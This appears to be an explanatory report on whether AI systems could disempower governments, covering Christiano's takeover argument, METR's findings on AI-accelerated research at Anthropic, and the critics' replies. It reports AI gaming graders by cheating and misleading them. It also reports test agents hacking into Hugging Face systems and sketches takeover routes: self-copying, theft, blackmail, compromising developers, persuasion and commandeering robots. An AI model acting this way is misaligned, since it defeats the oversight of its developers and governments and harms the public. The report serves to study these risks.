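# Could AI systems disempower governments? The national security argument and its critics

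## What does it mean to say that an AI system could disempower a government?

Some researchers argue that AI systems may soon be able to defeat or bypass a state's armed forces, police and administration. If they are right, the most advanced AI is a major national security concern, and an unusual one, because the threat to a government could come from a commercial product made and sold by a company under its own jurisdiction. Other experts expect AI to change economies and armies greatly without any government losing power. Much of the disagreement is about what AI will be able to do and when, but some of it arises because people use "disempower" to mean different things.

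### What a government would lose

In practice, a state's power rests on four things. It commands soldiers and police who can defeat anyone else in its territory. It collects the revenue to pay them. It controls enough information and communications to know what is happening and to get its orders through. And most officials, soldiers and citizens obey it most of the time without direct supervision.

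A government depends on the obedience of its soldiers and officials, which is easy to overlook. In August 2021 the Afghan republic had an army that was, on paper, much larger than the Taliban's, but the state collapsed within days as units surrendered or went home. An AI system without weapons could threaten a state if it could forge orders, drain the accounts that pay the troops or persuade enough officials to stay at home.

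To disempower a government is to leave it unable to enforce its decisions against an opponent on its own territory, even if it still formally exists. Diplomats of the fallen Afghan republic, for example, kept the country's seat at the United Nations for years after their government lost control of Kabul.

A disaster can do enormous harm without disempowering a government. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how an attacker could make digital thermostats cycle on and off every few minutes until the power surges burn out transformers that take years to replace. The government would still have its army, tax revenue and officials. In Liron Shapira's interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* (2026), Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the AI risk firm Gladstone AI, imagines a far worse case, a rogue AI incident in which 93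 million people lose power for a month and two million die. He expects Trump and Xi to meet afterwards, so even then both governments would still be in place and making decisions. A government can also lose a war without being disempowered. Finland ceded roughly a tenth of its territory to the Soviet Union in the 1940s and continued to govern the rest.

A government's gradual loss of power is harder to classify. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a path on which nobody seizes power. Firms and armies hand decisions to AI because competitors who do so outpace them, people lose the skills to take the work back, and switching the systems off becomes too disruptive to consider. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) describes work by Benjamin Boudreaux and Alvin Moon, researchers at the American research organisation, who have modelled how AI could erode human agency over time in this way.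 A government meets the definition of disempowerment when it cannot enforce an order against the systems or whoever runs them, and one that never gives such an order may not learn whether it could. Dependence alone is not enough, since every modern government also depends on electricity.

### Who would hold the power instead

The AI systems themselves could hold the power that a government loses. Paul Christiano (2026), in the first of his Hinton Lectures, defined an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and control what happens on Earth as humans do today, and in which anyone who wanted to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as a private person trying to stop the US military. Christiano ran safety work at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026 and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. An example would be an AI agent that copies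 itself into scattered datacentres, covers its expenses with stolen cryptocurrency and blackmails the officials who might order a shutdown.

A company, or a faction inside a company or government, could also hold the power by commanding AI systems that do exactly as they are told. Suppose a chief executive has the company's models lock ministries out of their own networks, then ignores a court order to stop. The AI is working as intended, and the person instructing it is at fault. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer who is wary of regulation and thinks democratic government is meant to be reactive, told Robert Wiblin that he worries about "power imbalances" if AI companies reach market values of $50 trillion.

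The holder could also be a foreign state. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "strategic monopoly" for a lead so large that one state dominates completely and decides its rivals' fate. A state whose AI could find all of a rival's hidden missile submarines and mobile launchers might dictate terms to the rival's government even if the rival's army were still intact.

How likely people think these outcomes are depends on whether they expect AI to become powerful enough and whether they expect its makers to keep control of it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI to overpower everyone else. Those who hold the extinction doctrine largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but expect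 humans to lose control of it. Those who hold the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much of the work people do without producing technology that lets one actor prevail over all others. In that case, a functioning state has more to fear from unemployment and propaganda than from overthrow. These categories are rough, and according to the paper, many experts hedge between them.

### Models, weights and superintelligence

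A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and a frontier AI company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains such models. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, explains how they are made in Yascha Mounk's interview *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*. Developers assemble huge numbers of computers and huge amounts of data, and an automatic procedure adjusts trillions of numbers, trillions of times, until the machine can hold a conversation. People understand this procedure but not why the resulting model works. Because nobody writes the model line by line, developers have no faulty line of code to find and correct when it does something they never intended.

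Those adjusted numbers are the model's weights. They fit in a file, and anyone who copies the file can run the model, given enough chips. Training a model costs far more than running it, which is why the chips matter and why the file is worth stealing. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, describes a powerful AI that could run as millions of copies on the computers used to train it. Each copy would work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world might slow it down. A thief who stole the weights of such a model and had a similar number of chips could also put millions of copies to work.

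The file containing a model's weights can be both commercially valuable and a national security concern because the abilities that customers pay for are often the dangerous ones. A model that can find software flaws for an owner to repair can find them equally well for an attacker. Knowledge of viruses can help people make vaccines or bioweapons, and Hendrycks and colleagues report that some leading systems without bioweapons safeguards already beat experts on numerous virology tests. Companies usually sell access to a model and keep the weights. Customers' requests then pass through the company's servers, where the company can refuse them, record them or close the account. These controls don't apply to someone who has the weights, but some developers publish theirs, and the result is called an open-weight model. Hendrycks and colleagues would let a technology spread freely where it helps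 defenders more than attackers. They think AI fails that test in biology and critical infrastructure, partly because power and water operators can take years to install a software fix. They concede that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is easier to defend.

Many versions of the argument assume superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at almost every task that matters for power, including research, strategy and persuasion. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky tried to make the argument without this assumption. He imagined an AI that could do only what a person can do working remotely from a computer. Using cost estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculated that once the system was trained, the computing power used to train it could run several hundred million copies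 for about a year each. That is over 100 times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces, and something like 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

Copies of an AI are not soldiers, and humans can shut down the servers they run on. Karnofsky replied that so many copies could make money, recruit human allies and acquire property where nobody would know to look, though he admitted that this part was speculative. The numbers do establish the narrower point that an AI need not be a genius to be a serious opponent if its copies are numerous and work together.

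### How this differs from the usual security case

People who make the usual national security argument treat AI as equipment. They expect it to give armies better weapons and intelligence services better analysis, so they think a country should have more of it than its rivals. The title of a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, reflects this view. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of mental tasks.

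According to the disempowerment argument, a government could lose power even if its country wins the race to build advanced AI. If the danger includes AI that nobody controls, or a domestic company with too much control over AI, then building it first offers no protection and rushing makes things worse. A summary page on Cold Takes warns against thinking about AI only in terms of making sure one's own country builds it first. Hendrycks and colleagues take the rivalry between states more seriously, but they also fear that officials in a race would accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control, and that the AIs would eventually win.

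They also think the best comparison for AI is with nuclear, chemical and biological technology. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, disagrees and argues that soldiers should explain to policymakers why the dangers of AI need a different frame from nuclear or chemical weapons. On disempowerment specifically, the article has the stronger argument. Nuclear strategy deals with weapons that don't act on their own, so it has little to offer a government whose weapon might.

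Jim Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, gave a more complete map. Mitre, a vice president of RAND, presented it to a subcommittee of the US Senate on 25 March 2025, drawing on a paper he had written with his colleague Joel Predd. Their five problems are:

1. **Wonder weapons.** AGI might suddenly give one side a decisive capability, such as a first cyber strike that leaves the enemy unable to strike back in kind.
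2. **Systemic shifts.** AGI might change the balance of power more gradually as armies adopt it, for instance by favouring those who hide over those who seek. Adopting the technology well may count for more than inventing it first.
3. **Empowered nonexperts.** AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" that talks an amateur through making a dangerous weapon.
4. **Artificial entities.** AGI might become autonomous enough to count as an actor in world affairs, and in the extreme case might resist attempts to turn it off.
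5. **Instability.** The race for AGI might itself start a conflict, since states act on what they believe their rivals can do, and they can be wrong.

Disempowerment by AI systems belongs under artificial entities, and disempowerment by a foreign state mostly under wonder weapons. The list has no place for a company or domestic faction that uses AI against its own government, since corporations appear only as competitors in the race. This omission matters because, as Mitre himself told the senators, government is not the one developing the technology.

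According to NSI, a US research firm that summarised his views under the same title (2025), Mitre has stressed that progress on one of these problems can make another worse. A crash programme to get the wonder weapon first, for example, would presumably leave less time to check whether the result was an artificial entity. The Washington Times (2025) opened its report of the testimony with the weapons, but Mitre had also advised the government to plan for a loss of control. RAND has been running exercises that simulate a cabinet-level meeting on the day after AGI arrives.

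### From essays to public dispute

In 2022 this subject was discussed mostly on blogs. Karnofsky expected many readers to find the idea of AI going to war with humans "comical and wild". He asked them to assume, for the sake of argument, that AI systems had for some reason set out together to overthrow humanity, and to consider who would win. He did not try to show that AI would want to do this. One reply, *analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, called the result "somewhat dramatic", citing the date, the hundreds of millions of copies, the secret "AI headquarters" and the total defeat of mankind. The criticism is fair, because the scenario requires many things to happen together. But Karnofsky was considering the defeat of the whole world at once. A single government would be a smaller target, although its allies might come to its aid.

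Official interest came next. In March 2024 Gladstone AI published the first assessment of catastrophic AI risk commissioned by the US government, as Shapira notes, and the RAND testimony followed a year later. In July 2026 AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and many people stopped treating the discussion as hypothetical. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar brought out a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It is on the reading list for an episode of The Long Game, the podcast of the former national security adviser Jake Sullivan and his deputy Jon Finer, about whether humans can keep control of AI that speeds up its own development. In November Christiano told an audience in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime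 soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) explained such a takeover to Canadian readers as AI having overpowered governments. Fakti's *Paul Christiano* (2026) reported the warning in Bulgaria, which has no frontier AI company.

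## Why do some researchers expect this soon, and why do others disagree?

Christiano expects AI to become far more capable within a few years, and perhaps within one, because he thinks AI systems are about to take over the work of improving AI. He gave his reasons in the Hinton Lectures and in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government* (2026), which together are the fullest recent statement of the case. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and on the committee that oversees safety practices across OpenAI, but he spoke only for himself in the lectures and the interview.

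### The argument in five steps

The argument has five premises:

1. **AI takes over AI research.** AI systems come to do most of what scientists and engineers at AI companies do now, including writing code, running experiments and deciding what to try next.
2. **Progress accelerates.** Better AI does better research, which produces better AI. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and if the feedback is strong enough it becomes an intelligence explosion, with years of progress in a few months.
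3. **AI surpasses people at nearly everything.** The acceleration lasts long enough to produce superintelligence.
4. **Developers cannot reliably control it.** The systems pursue goals that their makers did not intend, and the makers fail to notice or fail to stop them.
5. **Such systems could overcome a state.** Christiano thinks they could do it through hacking, political manipulation, robots and new weapons.

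A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. A company might fully automate its research, but progress might never speed up much because each improvement is harder to get than the last. Or AI might become more capable than people but still follow instructions, in which case the danger would come from the people giving them.

Christiano's main evidence that AI can take over research comes from mathematics. According to BetaKit, he said AI had produced more mathematical advances in October 2026 than the field had seen in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He granted that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power, but companies are also trying much harder to automate it. The comparison is suggestive, but the difference he conceded is large, because checking a formal proof takes little computing power, while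 testing an idea about how to train a model can occupy many chips for weeks.

According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he also cited evidence from outside mathematics, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety made up of jobs that take a freelancer about ten hours. AI systems did fewer than 2% of these jobs acceptably a year earlier, and now they do around 40%. That is very fast improvement, but systems that fail at about 60% of the jobs still need human supervision.

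The premise about acceleration affects the date more than the outcome. Christiano sees no evidence that progress will slow in the next four years. BetaKit reported him as saying that, if the record since 2018 is a guide, the world could by then have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything. If he is right about the trend, a government that gets through 2027 without an intelligence explosion could still face similar systems around 2030.

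Christiano thinks AI systems may be hard to control because of how companies train them. Training rewards a model for high scores, which it can get by cheating or by misleading whoever does the grading. When developers penalise the cheating they catch, the model sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly. In the Patel interview, Christiano said that better grading would help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He hopes AI systems will work out a solution during the intelligence explosion. That would require trusting research by systems whose honesty is in doubt, at a time when he expects people will barely be able to follow how the next model is made.

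A model that wants high scores might still do less damage than Christiano fears. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares most of his worries, lists several ways this could happen in a commentary on the interview. The model might lose interest once it had its score, it might decide that seizing more control was too risky, or people might notice before the damage was irreversible. Nobody knows how likely these possibilities are, but they show that a separate argument is needed to conclude that a model that cheats would also take over.

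### What Christiano's numbers mean

Christiano told Patel he saw "something like maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year if developers do not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that same year closer to 10% than to 1%. If developers go at full speed, without precautions that would slow them significantly, he thinks the risk is well above 10%. In the lectures, he gave roughly even odds of a takeover if people build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He did not limit that figure to a single year, and he hopes the real chance is much lower because he doesn't expect developers to take the fastest path.

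How do the 1 in 3 and the 10% fit together? Suppose that a takeover within the year requires superintelligence within the year. Then:

P(takeover) = P(superintelligence) × P(takeover, given superintelligence)

If there is a 33% chance that somebody builds superintelligence this year, and a 10% chance that it is built and takes over this year, then a superintelligence built this year has about a 30% chance of taking over before the year ends.

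But the two figures rest on different assumptions. The 1 in 3 assumes that nobody slows down, while the 10% appears to allow for a possible slowdown. If there is an even chance of a slowdown, and a slowdown would cut the chance of superintelligence within the year to 1 in 10, then the overall chance of superintelligence is about 22%, and the chance of takeover given superintelligence rises to about 46%. If "nearer 10% than 1%" means 6%, the chance of takeover given superintelligence falls to about 28%. The formula does not cover a takeover by a large number of weaker systems, or by a superintelligence that waits until the following year.

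The answer is unstable because its inputs are one person's judgements. Christiano told the Toronto audience that he has no quantitative model to produce such a number and no set of similar past events to count. His estimates have also changed considerably. In an earlier interview with Patel, *Preventing an AI takeover*, he gave a 15% chance of very powerful AI by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. This September, according to Infobae, he gave a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three. By November his one-year figure was close to 10%. Over the same two months he raised his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration from a half to about two thirds, but warned that the data deserved little confidence.

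In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, he changed his mind because of what AI had achieved in mathematics and computer science, and because of a report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. He also said that his most obvious past mistake as a forecaster was to expect slower progress. According to Infobae, Gizmodo pointed out that some AI safety organisations raise money and that urgency helps them do it, though it thought stopping at that explanation would be cynical. His numbers are best treated as the view of a well-informed person who has been revising in one direction, not as a basis for much calculation.

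### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The report that moved Christiano, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. It is the best public evidence on whether the first two premises are coming true. METR's investigators worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In an account quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they say they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and the efficiency of training methods, staff surveys and records of spending on AI agents, and interviewed about 15 key people.

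The central measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR limits this claim to well-specified tasks, where the goal is clear and someone can check the result.

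METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Infobae reported that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI but stresses that this share is very uncertain. Most of the help comes from AI assisting human researchers. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

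Anthropic's staff give much higher figures for their own work. Users of its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. Still, a twelvefold gain for individuals and a doubling for the company can both be true. If AI made 55% of the work twelve times faster and left the other 45% unchanged, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast. Work that AI can't speed up, such as waiting for an experiment to finish, limits the overall gain. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reported an eightfold increase in lines of code per engineer, but said that this almost certainly overstated the real gain.

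Anthropic's published estimates of acceleration were lower than METR's. Mowshowitz notes that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. (A system card is the document in which a company describes a new model's abilities and risks.) The card for Haiku 5.5 estimated 1.7 times. METR said its figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Both of Anthropic's estimates lie within METR's confidence interval, so they don't contradict METR's estimate.

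Even so, a doubling particularly matters at Anthropic because the company's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", as Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic meets the threshold when capabilities advance at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation and did not see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

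Outsiders cannot check most of this and have to rely on METR's word. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR disclosed that the company removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to verify, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to achieve it, which is a fair reason to withhold them.

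METR has at least been willing to contradict Anthropic. In a May review, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a small staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. This autumn it judged that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models and free use of them.

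### Two ways to doubt the acceleration

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist accepts that Anthropic sped up but questions why. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* compares Anthropic with OpenAI, whose public record shows its rate of progress roughly doubling in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic had no such jump then, but had one of about the same size in late 2025. It may have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did. If AI assistance were driving a second acceleration on top of that one, one might expect the industry's best models to be improving at four times the original rate by now, and they aren't.

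This is a good objection, and METR's public evidence doesn't rule it out. METR thinks that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI became the main cause later, but most of the evidence that could confirm this is redacted. If Anthropic had a one-off gain, its progress in 2027 should continue at roughly the new speed, whereas growing help from AI should make it faster still.

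Benchmarks may also overstate progress, because they favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real research is untidy. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a clear acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 but warned that tasks whose results are hard to verify may not have sped up as much. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technologist Ramez Naam, compares popular forecasts with data on how people use AI inside OpenAI and Google. The forecasts track the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can finish alone with a given rate of success. Naam found that, at an 80% success rate, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could handle grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

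Naam's data are evidence against the claim that AI is about to run a laboratory by itself. They are weaker evidence against METR's finding, because an AI that can work alone only for short stretches can still make human researchers much faster. METR found the acceleration at Anthropic, and Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has published less of the relevant kind. On the present evidence, AI helps a great deal with research but does not yet do it unaided. The argument depends on AI doing more than that, though perhaps not much more.

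### Would the feedback continue?

Doubling the speed of research would fall far short of an intelligence explosion. Each improvement in AI makes research faster but also uses up some of the easier discoveries, and whether the doubling leads to an explosion depends on which effect is stronger.

A simple example shows why people who agree about the present can disagree so much about next year. Suppose each step of progress doubles the speed of a company's research, and the first step takes a year. If later steps are no harder, the second takes six months, the third takes three, and the company completes an enormous number of steps before the second year ends. If each step needs twice as much research as the last, the added difficulty cancels out the added speed, and every step takes a year. If each needs three times as much, the steps take 1 year, then 1.5, then 2.25, and progress slows down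 even though the company's research speed keeps doubling.

Nobody has measured this balance well. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the METR assessment, have worked on it directly. In July, METR published their introduction to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper that models how AI may accelerate AI research and the resulting feedback. At Anthropic, METR saw no significant limit in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of these limits changed several times during the investigation, and it said it was not confident in its conclusion.

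Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, the "naive extrapolation" gives superintelligence within a year. It is naive because it assumes that gains in speed will keep outweighing the increasing difficulty of further progress, and researchers disagree about whether they will.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, puts it above 50%. Erdil said that he differs from both Kokotajlo and Christiano mainly in how much he believes in a "software-only singularity". This is a feedback loop in which AI systems find more and more efficient ways to use a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of data, and which continues through many orders of magnitude of improvement.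 Erdil puts the chance of this over the next three years at 10–20% because he thinks the evidence doesn't justify a higher figure.

Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. Today's models need far more data than people do to learn something new, but he expects weaknesses like this to "melt away relatively quickly" once progress accelerates. This reasoning could be circular, because if slow learning is one of the things that stops AI from doing research alone, the acceleration can't begin until somebody fixes it. His argument works if AI can automate research despite that weakness and then use the extra speed to remove it. METR's finding partly supports him, since Anthropic's research sped up while the models still had such weaknesses.

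Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but by the end of next year he expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam and control robots that do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. If he is right, an AI would still have to rely heavily on people to act in the physical world in 2027.

The two also differed about how powerful AI would treat humans, and about how reassuring it is that current systems mostly seem nice. Kokotajlo claimed that people will probably lose control within a couple of years unless companies slow down substantially. He corrected Patel on one point, saying he does not think that everyone will probably be dead by then. Patel had expected a debate but found that they agreed on more than he thought. Both hold that even the lower probability calls for a serious plan. A defence ministry that saw a one-in-five chance of a rival state acquiring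 an overwhelming weapon within about two years would act on it.

Even people close to the subject have underestimated the recent pace of AI progress. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. These misses are a reason to doubt dates as late as Erdil's. They are a weaker reason to adopt Christiano's, because a forecaster can underestimate progress on benchmarks and still be right that real-world work changes slowly. In an essay he discussed on The Long Game, Patel predicted AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, which is later than Christiano fears and well before Erdil's median date for full automation.

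### The slow-adoption objection

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists associated with Princeton, reject the framework behind most of these forecasts. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a capability gives nobody power until people put it to use, which takes decades. They distinguish the invention of a method, the development of useful products, and the slow process in which organisations adopt those products and reorganise around them. Factories had electric motors for decades before gaining much from them, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. Hospitals, courts and armies move even more slowly, because mistakes there can do serious harm and the law often requires a person to answer for them.

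They apply the same reasoning to control. They say a system has to perform well on less important decisions before an organisation lets it make important ones, so people would usually notice a badly behaved AI long before it had much power to abuse. They prefer to ask how much power people give AI rather than how intelligent it is, because institutions can decide the former.

This is persuasive as an account of how AI will change the economy. Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled, and slow adoption by customers is one possible explanation. The account also exposes a weakness in the argument that superintelligence would lead to the defeat of a state. An AI that can design a better drone still needs somebody to build it, and Narayanan and Kapoor would add that defenders will also be using AI.

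The objection has less force against the rest of the argument. An AI company does not have to persuade hospitals or ministries before it uses a model in its own research. METR's account shows how short the delay can be. The models behind Anthropic's recent acceleration were internal ones that no customer had bought, The Indian Express reported, and Anthropic finished training them only between July and October. If only AI research needs to be automated early, slow adoption elsewhere offers little protection. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that research is also slowed, for example by the time and chips that experiments require. The dispute would then come back to the question on which Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree.

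The slow-adoption argument also depends on AI gaining power only when people hand it over. AI agents can instead gain access by hacking, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. Trial periods on minor tasks offer less protection if models learn to cheat where graders don't look, because a clean record might then mean only that nobody caught them. Firms and armies also face competitive pressure to hand over decisions, which discourages long trials.

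Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger where power depends on people and physical things. An AI would have to get soldiers, officials, factories or machines to act for it, or stop them from acting for the government, and its intelligence alone is not enough to show that it could do so quickly.

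## By what means could AI overcome a state?

Christiano expects AI systems to have an advantage over humanity in four areas: hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. Ajeya Cotra has described a fifth route, in which governments rely on AI for their own defence until AI systems no longer need to defeat them. These routes could also support one another. For example, AI systems could use stolen money to pay people to look after machines.

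Some experts think such lists are too vague to take seriously. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, calls the doomsday arguments "sci-fi" in the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) and says they help AI companies recruit.

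Carl Shulman, who has long worked on AI risk, gave a partial answer on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, using an analogy to chess. Strong players know that a better position tends to lead to captures later, even when they can't say which ones. Similarly, nobody can name the software flaw that a future AI will exploit, but people know a good deal about hacking, robotic equipment and bargaining with human factions. This is a good reason to examine in general terms how an AI could overcome a state. Nobody can be as confident about this as a chess player, though, because that confidence comes from millions of recorded games and no AI has yet fought a state.

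### Hacking

Orders, intelligence reports, tax payments and soldiers' wages travel through computers, so an attack on government networks would threaten the state's information and its revenue. The AI would need little more than the skill to break in and a way to keep enough chips running to work on many targets at once. BetaKit reported that Christiano told his Toronto audience that current systems are already adept at complex attacks on businesses and governments.

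Turning a break-in into lasting control is much harder. An intruder who shuts down a ministry's network stops its orders from going out, but that doesn't make soldiers obey the intruder. In December 2015 hackers cut the power to more than 200,000 Ukrainian customers, and engineers restored it within hours by driving to the substations and working the switches by hand. A more capable attacker could do far more damage and attack repeatedly. But a government that still has loyal staff, paper, radios and vehicles can keep giving orders for a while, though it would struggle to collect taxes.

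Forged orders are more dangerous than no orders, particularly where weapons respond to them automatically. According to the Los Angeles Times, RAND researchers concluded last year that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command systems have strict safeguards. They said this could change if AI became part of the chain of decisions or gained unauthorised access. The safeguards therefore depend partly on armed forces continuing to keep AI out of these systems.

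An AI's first target might well be the company that runs it, because the company controls its servers and its training. Mowshowitz thinks many people disagree with Christiano here because they doubt that such an incident would grow into anything larger. Mowshowitz himself finds it plausible that an AI that had secretly compromised its developer would keep expanding its control, if only to protect what it already had. Having a motive to expand doesn't mean the AI would succeed, and each new network it entered would add people who might notice something wrong.

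### Persuasion and politics

A government also needs people to obey it, and an AI could try to influence their loyalty. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano said that an AI opposing a company or a government could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. He imagined a government taking dramatic action to shut AI down, when a person on the street might not be able to tell whether AI had caused the crisis or the government or the technology companies were abusing AI.

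The AI in this example only has to create enough doubt that judges, soldiers and voters withhold support for the shutdown while they work out what is going on, which doesn't require convincing anyone that it should rule. It would need access to channels that people trust, and probably some people willing to speak or act for it.

The best evidence on how persuasive AI is comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and two other universities ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy position on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted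 with an AI about a non-political topic.

The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Four of the debaters were world champions. The AI beat the debaters even though they helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
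|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters then spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. They matched it only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. Normally it sent about 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54.

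The AI seems to persuade people largely by making many claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were very bad at noticing which persuaders were telling them falsehoods. Anyone running such a system, or a system acting on its own, would therefore face few immediate consequences for making things up.

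In the fourth experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. But when the researchers went back to people from the first three experiments, most of them about ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

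This falls far short of political control. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to chat, and they heard no opposing argument during the conversation. Holding one 14-minute conversation with each of 40 million voters would take more than nine million hours of voters' time, even if computers could handle their side of every conversation. As Hackenburg and colleagues point out, how many people a message reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is. Persuading someone to give away part of a £1 bonus is also very different from persuading them to disobey an order and risk prison.

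But an AI might not need to persuade millions. A plot against a government could depend on a few network administrators, generals or bank officials, and an AI could spend months on each of them and offer money or make threats. The study doesn't test that. Hackenburg and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or make it grow. They also note people may be harder to win away from someone they already know and trust, which is how most officers regard their commanders.

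### Drones and robots

To overcome a state, an AI would eventually have to control physical places such as police stations, and it would need soldiers or machines to match the state's force. BetaKit reported Christiano's concern that an AI could commandeer robots and other physical infrastructure. This would be much quicker than building its own machines, which would require factories, electricity, spare parts and probably years. To take over machines that people had already built, the AI might need only access to their software.

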